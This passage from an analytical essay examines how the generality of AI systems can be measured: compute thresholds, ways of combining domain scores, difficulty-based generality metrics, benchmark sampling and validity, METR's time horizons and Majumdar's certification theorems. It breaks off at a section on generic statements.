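The threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate the computation before training starts, while testing a model on a wide range of tasks is expensive and first requires agreement on the tasks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore needed about 3 × 10^23 operations, which meets the threshold. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects, so the threshold gives a sensible result here. But hardly anyone thought GPT-3 was AGI, so the legal category is far from AGI.

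Computation measures how much work went into training a model, whatever the training was for. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played only the board game Go, also exceed 10^23. The requirement about outputs keeps such programs out of the legal category. But it cannot separate a broad language model from one trained with the same amount of computation only on weather reports, since both produce text. Distinguishing them would require examining what each model can do.

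The relationship between computation and ability also changes as methods improve. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, a quarter of GPT-3's total and below the threshold, although the computation used to generate its training data may also count. Yet Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, while GPT-3, which is above the threshold, scored 44%.

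These errors may be tolerable for the EU's purpose, because a regulator mainly needs to know which companies to ask for documents. A simple rule that is right in most cases can be better than a precise one that takes months to apply. The difficult cases still depend on what counts as "a wide range of distinct tasks", which the Act does not specify and which cannot be worked out from the number 10^23.

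## Combining uneven scores into one verdict

Even after people agree on a list of tasks, they have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose everyone accepts the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* and weights them equally. System X scores 57 out of 100 in every domain. System Y scores 100 in five domains and 14 in the other five. Both average 57, the same as GPT-5, but other ways of combining the scores would give the two systems very different overall results.

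### When strengths make up for weaknesses

If system X scores 57 in each of ten domains, and system Y scores 100 in five and 14 in the other five, both have an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 57. Y's high scores fully make up for its low ones. They make up for less under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, giving 57 for X and about 37 for Y. If each system is judged by its lowest score, high scores don't compensate at all, and X gets 57 and Y gets 14.

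Counting the domains in which a system reaches a bar can favour either system, depending on where the bar is set. The same is true of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality, because an agent's level depends on what it has mastered. According to Lassiter and Bent, an agent at the second level has mastered a group of closely related tasks, such as board games, while one at the fifth can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. X belongs at the top level if a score of 50 counts as mastery, but if mastery requires 60, X has mastered nothing and ranks below Y.

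The best rule depends on how many domains each job involves and whether some of the work can be given to someone else. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of completing a task in that domain, and success in one domain doesn't affect success in another. If every job involves a single domain, and all domains come up equally often, X and Y complete the same number of jobs in the long run, and the arithmetic mean is the right summary. If every job involves all ten domains, X completes about one job in 276 and Y about one in 18,600. The geometric mean ranks systems correctly for such jobs, since it is the tenth root of the chance of success. But a manager who can give the work in Y's weak domains to someone else should prefer Y, which does the rest perfectly.

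The lowest score matters most when failure in any domain would be disastrous, or when nobody knows which domains will matter. Y's lowest score, 14, is also its average under the worst possible weighting, by Majumdar's theorem.

### A measure that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean in *A Definition of AGI* because a system could get a high total while completely lacking memory or reasoning. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain. His measure uses a family of averages, with a number p that controls how much compensation they allow:

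AGI_p = [ (1/n) Σ max(s_i, ε)^p ]^(1/p).

Here n is the number of domains and s_i is the score in domain i. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. At 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The small number ε is a floor that replaces any score of zero, because a zero would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate.

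The final score, which he calls AGI_AUC, is the average of AGI_p as p runs from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp.

The table gives Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, based on an early version of their scores in which GPT-5 averaged 58. The other rows apply his formula to X, Y and a system Z, which scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AGI_AUC |
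|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| X | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Y | 57 | 47 | 37 | 30 | 25 | 39 |
| Z | 90 | 81 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The measure does what Fourati wants with X and Y, but its result for Z is hard to accept. Z is perfect in nine domains and still scores slightly below Y, which does badly in five. The physicist born deaf would have a profile much like Z's if she had full marks in everything that doesn't depend on hearing.

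One near-zero score can dominate the result in this way because the stricter averages are sensitive to ratios. If Z improved from 0 to 1 in its weakest domain, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but its AGI_AUC would rise from 38 to about 56. Fourati acknowledges that strict averages can collapse when a profile is uneven, and he averages over a range of p partly to soften this. The scores also depend on the range he chose. If p ran only from 0 to 1, Z would score about 74 and Y about 47.

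GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 also depends on the floor, the small number that replaces its zero for storing new memories. Fourati gives the floor as 10^(−6). If that means a millionth of a point on the 100-point scale, the geometric mean would be about 10. The published 16 fits a floor of a millionth of the whole scale, or a ten-thousandth of a point. With a floor of one point, the mean would be about 39, even though no memory test could distinguish between these floors.

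Strict averages also depend on how finely the domains are divided. GPT-5 got 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers five skills. It scored 100 in three of them, 50 in another and 0 in adapting to feedback. Fourati calculates that using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one within this domain lowers the 70 to 19, or to about 5 if all five skills count equally. Finer divisions expose more zeros, and if each test question were its own domain, anyone who got one wrong would have a lowest score of zero.

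Fourati supports his strict scoring with evidence that human abilities depend on one another. For example, poor working memory limits how well people reason. But if poor memory limits a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be lower, so a further penalty partly counts the same weakness twice. The argument works better for jobs that need several abilities at once, which separate domain tests don't cover.

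He also compares his results with other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages from unrelated tests to match. GPT-5.6 Sol's later success on ARC-AGI-2, for example, does not show whether it can remember last week's conversation.

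### Generality up to a level of difficulty

Fourati's measure needs a list of domains. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) orders tasks by difficulty instead. It defines an agent as fully general if the agent can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. An assistant that can do all simple tasks and no hard ones would be fully general but not very capable.

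One example of the problem involves two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first agent's task scores vary much less, so it looks more general. But each task consists of four questions, and sorting the questions by subject shows that this agent always fails in one subject. The second agent does well on the easy questions in every subject and badly on the hard ones.

For each difficulty h, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent does successfully. A graph of ψ against h is called the agent characteristic curve. Three quantities come from it:

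- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.
- Generality is 1/S.

M is larger when an agent's successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it. In that case 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 100, with equally many tasks at each level in each of the ten domains. X does every task up to difficulty 57 and none above it. Y does every task in its five strong domains but only those up to difficulty 14 in the other five. Y's curve is therefore 1 up to difficulty 14 and 0.5 above that. Both systems have a capability of 57, but X has a spread of 0 and Y a spread of 43, so X is more general.

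X's domain scores don't guarantee this result, though. If X succeeded on 57% of tasks at every difficulty, its domain scores would be the same, but its spread would be about 49.5, making it less general than Y. A system can therefore have even scores across domains without being general in this sense. If it often fails at easy tasks, it is unpredictable even if it fails equally often in every domain.

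Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality don't always go together. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.03. In another test, people and computer programs had to work out patterns in series of letters. Two simple programs solved some difficult series that followed one kind of pattern but failed on easier series that followed others. Both programs were highly capable but less general than most of the people. A researcher can calculate capability and generality for a single agent, which is impossible with a common factor.

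Raw spread is hard to compare between systems with very different capabilities. A specialist that can do only tasks between difficulties 90 and 91 has a spread of about 13, which is less than Y's mainly because the specialist has so few successes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalised scale, on which a perfect step like X's scores 1, an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty scores 0, and one that can do only the hardest tasks scores −1. Y scores about 0.5 and the specialist about −0.9.

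### A formula that penalises capability

Dhar and colleagues also use agent characteristic curves, because two systems can have the same average even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But they use another formula for spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system does successfully. They take generality to be 1/S and say that their formula follows the 2021 paper.

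Suppose a system succeeds at every task up to difficulty h and fails at every harder one. The average difficulty of its successes is h/2, and the squared distances from that average add up to h³/12, whereas the original formula gives zero. This spread grows with h, so a more capable system of this kind appears less general.

| System | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
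|---|---|---|---|
| X, everything up to 57 | 57 | 0 | 124 |
| Y | 57 | 43 | 231 |
| Perfect system, everything up to 100 | 100 | 0 | 289 |
| Specialist, only tasks from 90 to 91 | 1 | 13 | 0.3 |

The new formula still ranks X above Y, but it makes the perfect system the least general of the four and the specialist by far the most general. A developer could raise a system's generality score by removing its ability to do harder tasks. Dividing by capability would turn the formula into an ordinary variance, but this doesn't solve the problem because X's variance would be h²/12, which also grows with h.

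Dhar and colleagues wanted a small spread to mean that a system succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines sharply. But their formula measures how close together a system's successes are, wherever they fall on the scale. Going back to the 2021 formula would fix this. Their argument that an average is not enough doesn't depend on the mistake.

### Who sets the difficulty scale?

Even with the original formula, someone has to decide which tasks are hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two ways. A researcher can use features of the task, such as the size of a maze or the number of smells a rat has to remember, or can call a task hard if most agents fail it. With the second method, the results depend on which agents are in the sample.

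They show how much the choice of difficulty measure can matter, using 419 programs that sort irises into three species. When they measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured it by how many tests a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, which separates groups by drawing boundaries between them. The most capable program also changed.

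Any system is perfectly general on some difficulty scale, because one can rate every task it can do as easy and every task it fails as hard. If we build such a scale for Y and mix tasks at random within the easy and hard groups, Y's spread falls from 43 to 0 and X's rises from 0 to about 46. This reverses their ranking, although neither system has changed.

Nobody would seriously propose that scale, but reasonable scales also differ. A language model that can solve advanced maths problems but struggles to count the letters in "raspberry" is far from general on a scale based on human performance, but could look quite general on one based on the performance of other models. The human scale is probably more useful to a company that wants to predict where a system will fail its customers, since people tend to assume that a system that can do a hard task can also do an easy one.

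### Breadth as entropy

Goertzel's 2010 measure of generality separates breadth from level in another way. He later called it "intellectual breadth", and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes it as largely independent of how capable a system is. It uses entropy, which is highest when something is spread evenly. In a version simplified to ten equally weighted domains, one divides each score by the total, so that the results q_i add up to 1, and calculates

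H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

X has an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten domains. Y has 2.86 bits, the same as a system with equal scores in about 7.3 domains and zeros elsewhere. Z has 3.17 bits, equivalent to exactly nine domains. Entropy seems to describe Z more fairly than Fourati's measure does, because Z's single zero lowers its count by one domain.

However, entropy does not depend on how high the scores are. A system that scores 1 out of 100 in every domain also has an entropy of 3.32 bits. This is acceptable if one also reports the average score, but improvement can also reduce entropy. If X went from 57 to 100 in mathematics and stayed the same elsewhere, its entropy would fall slightly, to 3.29 bits. It would be odd to call X less broad when it could do everything it did before and more. Entropy measures how balanced a system's abilities are, which is only part of what people mean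 by breadth.

### Rankings when tasks disagree

Since scores in different domains may not be comparable, one could ignore their size and use only each domain's ranking of the systems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which tasks vote for models. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from the study of voting then applies. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that combines rankings can meet all of these conditions:

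- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Many ranking-based benchmarks count how often each model beats another, which violates the last condition. X and Y each win five domains, so they tie. If we add a third system that scores 50 everywhere, X beats it in ten domains and Y in five, so X leads Y by 15 wins to 10. If the third system scores 60 everywhere instead, X never beats it and Y beats it in five domains, so Y leads X by 10 wins to 5. The order of X and Y therefore depends on the third system's scores, even though their own scores haven't changed.

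Benchmarks that average scores avoid this problem but have a related one. Adding noise to a test has the same effect on the ranking as giving it less weight. Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shouldn't change which model is better at the test, but it shrinks the gaps between scores. If half the answers in one of Y's strong domains were random, Y's lead there would shrink from 43 points to 21.5, and X would have the higher average.

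Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tests in a benchmark disagreed about the ranking of models, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. To measure instability, they searched for the noise that would disturb the overall ranking most. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, and three artificial ones for comparison, the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96. OpenLLM, whose six tests range from commonsense to maths, had a disagreement of 0.82, and noise could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tests, had a disagreement of 0.13, and noise could reverse 12% of pairs. Greater disagreement similarly went with less stability in eleven benchmarks that use rankings, where they added extra models instead of noise.

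These are worst cases, and the noise could replace 99% or more of the answers in a test, which is almost the same as removing the test. Whether such a change is "irrelevant", as Zhang and Hardt call it, depends on whether the original weights had a purpose. A hospital that chose its weights to match its own work need not worry that other weights would change the ranking, but this is a concern for a benchmark with arbitrary equal weights. It is also a problem for measuring breadth, because a good test of breadth should include very different tasks, and those are the most likely to rank the systems differently.

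### Leaving some systems unranked

Another option is to rank one system above another only when it does everything the other does and more. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) defines "more adaptable" this way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and criticises placing AI systems on a single line from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence.

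The drawback is that many pairs of systems can't be ranked. If scores in the ten domains were unrelated, one system would beat another in all ten about once in 512 comparisons. Real scores tend to rise together, so clear cases are more common. GPT-5, for example, scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in seven, so it comes out ahead on any reasonable average of the ten. X and Y can't be ranked this way, and someone choosing between them would need to know which five domains Y is good at.

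## Inferring from tested tasks to untested ones

A firm that tests a system on 300 tasks usually wants to know how it will do on the thousands it plans to hand over next year. Whether the results carry over depends mostly on how the firm chose the 300. If it chose them well, a small test can support a claim about a very large class of tasks. Most AI benchmarks fall well short of that, and some critics think no benchmark can ever support a claim of generality.

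### A random sample with no failures

Suppose a translation agency has a list of all the letters it handled last year. It draws 300 at random, and the system translates every one acceptably. If the system would fail on 1% of the whole list, it would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of translating all 300 acceptably. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate for the list is below about 1%. After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

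A sample of 300 letters is about as informative for a list of ten million as for a list of ten thousand. If some letters matter more than others, the agency can draw them in proportion to their weights, and the 1% then refers to a share of the total weight. Weaker claims need far fewer tasks. A firm that tolerates failure on 30% of its work could be 95% confident that a system meets that standard if it completed all of nine randomly chosen tasks.

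With one attempt per letter, the agency can estimate how often attempts fail, but not how many letters the system handles unreliably. A system might fail 1% of attempts because it gets 10% of the letters wrong 10% of the time. If the bar is a success rate above 90% on each letter, the 300 attempts show only that at least about 90% of the letters meet it. Even a system that makes no mistakes in the sample may not be able to do everything on the list. A kind of letter that makes up 0.5% of the total has a 22% chance of being absent from the sample.

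### How real tests differ from a random sample

The agency had a list to draw from, but nobody has a list of all reasoning problems, let alone of every mental task people can do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be available. Items chosen for their availability can differ from other tasks of the same kind in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

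Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. This preference can leave much of the work untested. Suppose software can grade 60% of a firm's tasks, and an AI system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from that 60%. Its failure rate over all the firm's work could be anywhere from zero to about 41%, because the test provides no direct evidence about the other 40%.

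If a model saw the test items in training, its score may reflect memory. A model that has memorised 40% of a test and can do half of the rest will score 70%, but only 50% on new items. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, probably has this problem, since models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can lose its value even if no model sees the answers, because researchers keep the methods that raise their scores on it, and over time those methods become tailored to that test.

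### A thousand items in ten groups

Even without these problems, a test may contain less information than its length suggests, because similar items tend to produce similar results. Suppose a benchmark has ten groups of 100 items, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians divide the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation:

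1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 30.7 ≈ 33.

The thousand items carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. If a system scores 80%, the usual margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for a thousand independent items.

Adding items to the same groups makes almost no difference. Even with a million items in each group, the benchmark would be equivalent to only about 33 independent items. A benchmark with the original number of items, but in a hundred groups of ten, would be equivalent to 270. Dhar and colleagues argue for testing on many tasks because their theorem shows that learning across n tasks tightens the bound on how far future performance can differ from measured performance by a factor of about √n. That factor is 32 for a thousand independent tasks, but closer to 6 if the tasks are as similar as the items in this example.

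Few benchmark designers make such corrections. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The calculation assumes that the ten groups are a sample from many possible groups. If a firm has exactly ten kinds of work and the benchmark covers all of them, the similarity within groups does not weaken the evidence, because the results don't need to generalize to other kinds. The same thousand results can therefore be strong evidence about one class of tasks and weak evidence about another.

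### Naming the universe

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues built a theory of testing around this point in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Under generalizability theory, as they called it, a tester has to name the "universe" that a score is meant to represent, which is the set of observations the tester would have accepted in place of the ones made, such as other questions, subjects, judges or days. A test-taker's universe score is the average over all of these observations. The tester then estimates how much each source of variation could move the observed score away from the universe score.

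Suppose many AI systems take a test with ten subjects and 100 questions in each. An analyst finds that differences between the systems' overall ability have a variance of 100. Systems also have their own strong and weak subjects, which adds a variance of 100 for each subject, and their results on single questions add another 1,600. If the universe includes many other subjects, the error variance of a system's average is 100/10 + 1,600/1,000 = 11.6. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from universe scores, here 100/111.6, or 0.90. (This version is for comparing systems, so it ignores the fact that some subjects are harder for all of them.)

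| Test | Universe | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjects, 100 questions each | Many subjects | 11.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 subjects, 200 questions each | Many subjects | 10.8 | 0.90 |
| 20 subjects, 50 questions each | Many subjects | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| 10 subjects, 100 questions each | These ten subjects only | 1.6 | 0.99 |

The top and bottom rows use the same test and the same scores. If the universe is only the ten subjects, a system's strength in one of them is part of what the tester wants to measure, but if the universe is wider, the system may just have been lucky that the test included that subject. The theory doesn't determine which universe the tester should choose, and its figures apply to a wider universe only if the ten subjects are a fair sample of it.

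### Benchmarks that claim to be general

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) was the first full statement of the objection to "general" benchmarks, although Kiri Wagstaff had made parts of it in 2012. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks for broad abilities such as "language understanding" resemble this museum. They set AGI itself aside because claims about one broad ability already have the problem.

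One of Raji and colleagues' main examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tests from 2018. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining eight or nine tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Their other main example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but in the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Companies nevertheless drew large conclusions from such tests. In 2021 Microsoft said that its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, was an important milestone toward general AI.

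This is a convincing criticism of GLUE and ImageNet, neither of which was sampled from a defined class. But Raji and colleagues go too far when they also argue that no dataset could measure general capabilities, partly because every dataset is finite and specific. A finite sample is enough when the class is defined. A pollster can learn how a country will vote by asking a thousand people, as long as there is a register of voters to draw from. The museum had no equivalent of that register, because nobody could say what "everything" included. Raji and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks for well-defined tasks and investigating broader abilities in other ways, for example by analysing a system's errors.

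Raji and colleagues call the fault a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Better sampling would not fix this. A perfect random sample of school arithmetic problems would support a claim about school arithmetic, but it would not show that those problems test "reasoning". In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These counts are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

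Psychologists check construct validity partly through correlations. Kearns explains that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Current benchmarks meet the first condition much better than the second. In Epoch AI's data, scores on benchmarks from different categories correlate nearly as strongly as scores within a category, so a high maths score predicts other maths scores only slightly better than it predicts coding scores. These correlations help predict scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they give little reason to think that each test measures the particular ability in its name.

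### Predicting success from what a task demands

When testers can't sample tasks at random, they can try to work out which features of a task make a system fail and then look for those features in new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, each describing a demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. Most demands are rated from 0 to "5 or more". For example, in one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for arithmetic. Two of the scales cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes, and a separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

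Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest of them 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability, unlike the average, therefore carries over to a new mixture of questions.

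The ratings also revealed gaps between what benchmarks are meant to measure and what they require. A set of civil service exam questions intended to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on many other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict the model's results from only the ratings of each question. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from tasks used in training, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for benchmarks left out of its training. A language model trained to predict success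 from the text of the questions did equally well on tasks used in training and slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which uses another name for the same method, reports that it predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, so the AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.75 are probably better guides to unfamiliar tasks.

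An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for deciding whether to trust a system with one important job. It is less of a problem for estimating breadth, because errors on single tasks can cancel out. Breadth estimates depend more on whether the predicted probabilities are right on average, and on unseen benchmarks they were off by only about four percentage points. The method needs only the text of a task, so it can also make predictions for tasks that would be expensive to run or hard to score.

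However, it replaces random sampling with the assumption that demands affect success in new tasks as they did in old ones. The benchmarks covered only text, and only about 300 of the questions were useful for measuring how well models understand other minds. A model could do badly on a task rated as easy if the task depends on something the scales leave out, such as keeping a customer happy over several months. The most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. On new benchmarks, predictions were also less accurate for o1 and other reasoning models than for most older models, partly because too few questions were hard enough to make the reasoning models fail.

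### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of tasks on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave models 170 tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of four-hour tasks, a larger share of shorter ones and a smaller share of longer ones.

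Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a four-hour horizon may not hold for four-hour tasks of other kinds. Most of the tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. They don't require a model to negotiate with a colleague or find out what a client wants. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback and limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. The horizon therefore describes fairly tidy software work and may overestimate what a model can do in an ordinary software job.

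Long tasks are also scarce, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the total number of tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even if those 31 were independent and a model passed all of them, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 9%. METR accounts for similarity between tasks by resampling whole families of them when it calculates its margins of error, which can be very wide. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

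In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used existing benchmarks to make rougher estimates for other kinds of work. The best models had horizons of around an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding. On tests of operating a computer through its screen, their horizons were only about two minutes, though METR thought poor tools might be part of the reason. Rates of improvement varied less, with the horizon doubling every two to six months in most domains and more slowly for self-driving cars. So in 2025 METR's software results were a reasonable guide to how fast models were improving at several other kinds of work, but a bad guide to how long a task they could do there.

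### Majumdar on transfer

Majumdar, who proved that a system can be general under one weighting and not under another, also has theorems about evidence. One concerns a system that practises on n tasks drawn at random from a class and adapts to them. Let Ĝ be its average score on the tasks it practised on and G its expected score on new tasks from the same class, both between 0 and 1. Then

|E[G − Ĝ]| ≤ √(2I/n).

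E is the average over all possible sets of practice tasks. I is the mutual information between the adapted system and its practice tasks, which measures how much the system depends on the particular tasks it got. A system that memorises answers has a high I. With 1,000 tasks and an I of 5, the practice score is within 0.1 of the true score on average. With an I of 500, the limit on the average gap is 1, so the practice score might be worthless.

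Majumdar concludes that when I is small, gains seen in testing "cannot reliably certify" large gains across the class. His formula implies the opposite, because a small I narrows the gap and makes the practice score more trustworthy. He may mean that a system that takes in little from practice can't have learned much. That is plausible, but it limits the amount of transfer rather than how well a test can detect it.

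A second bound, in his appendix, limits the benefit of practice itself to √(2I), where I is now the mutual information between the new task and the practice data. If the new task is drawn independently, as in his definition of transfer, I is zero. The bound would then mean that practice never helps on average, which is false, since people get better at crosswords with practice. It would also mean that no system could meet his definition of AGI, which requires practice to help.

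The main theorem is sound, but it applies to scores on tasks the system has practised on. It is best understood as a precise version of the worry about exposure in training. A tester who draws new tasks after training ends can use ordinary sampling, as the translation agency did.

### Majumdar on certification

Majumdar's best-known claim is that no procedure can certify generality from a system's code. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as always giving correct sums. For any such property, no program can read the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. Majumdar defines generality as a property of behaviour, so he concludes that no program can decide it from code. He adds that a system cannot certify itself this way either, and he thinks this rules out plans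 in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and checks that each new version is general.

Rice's theorem rules out a certifier that handles every possible system and never makes a mistake. It leaves open whether someone could prove that one particular system is general, or could be right 95% of the time. A tester can also run the system and see what happens instead of working from the code. People have good reasons to trust calculators, even though the theorem applies equally to them.

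The theorem may not apply to many of the cases Majumdar has in mind. It depends on programs that might run forever, or on an endless supply of inputs. If the task class is a finite list and the budget sets a time limit for each task, a program could in principle run the system on every task and count the successes. This would settle the question, though it would be impractical for a long list.

Another of his theorems, about testing rather than code, holds that no finite number of randomly drawn tasks allows a tester to decide correctly whether a system is general under every possible weighting. This is true of borderline cases. If the definition permits failure on 10% of tasks, no realistic test can distinguish a system that fails on exactly 10% from one that fails on 10.0001%. But the example in his proof is not borderline, because it compares a weighting under which the system meets the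 requirement with another that moves more than 10% of the weight to a task it fails. If the system had no failures under the original weighting, a test of 300 random tasks would miss the difference less than once in ten trillion tries.

Testers can handle borderline cases by deciding which mistake they most want to avoid. Whatever the weighting, a system that fails on 1% of tasks or more has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks drawn according to that weighting. A tester who certifies only systems that pass all 300 will therefore rarely approve one that falls short of 99%, but will also reject some systems that meet that requirement. For example, a system that fails on 0.5% of tasks will fail at least one of the 300 about 78% of the time.

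## Why broad ability is mistaken for complete ability

Few people see a random sample of a system's work. They hear that it passed an exam, or watch it do something impressive, and have to guess what else it can do. Many come to believe that a system that can do many things can do almost anything. This can happen without anyone misleading them, because people rarely specify how much AI can do when they describe its abilities.

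### "Ducks lay eggs"

Linguists call sentences like "ducks lay eggs" generics. A generic makes a general claim without a word such as "all", "most" or "some", and no fixed percentage makes it true. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although only adult females lay them, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although more than 99% of mosquitoes don't. Yet they reject "books are paperbacks" even though they know that more than half of books are paperbacks.

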